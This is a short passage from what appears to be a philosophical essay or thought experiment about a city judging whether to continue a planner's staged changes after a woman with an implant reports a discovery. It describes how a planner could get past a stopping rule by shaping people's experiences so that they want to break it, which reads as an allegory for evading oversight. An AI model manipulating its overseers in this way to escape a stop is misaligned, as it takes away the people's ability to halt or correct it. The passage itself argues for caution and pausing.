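The initial judge cannot settle this by reading her account. If the judge treats every such report as a change of values, the city will ignore real discoveries that people can make only by living through a stage. But accepting every report as a discovery would let the planner get past any stopping rule by first giving people experiences that make them want to break it. A city that doubts its planner's aims should probably prefer to pause, since it can still approve the next stage later. The woman may then wait for years while people who have never had the implant decide whether to believe her.
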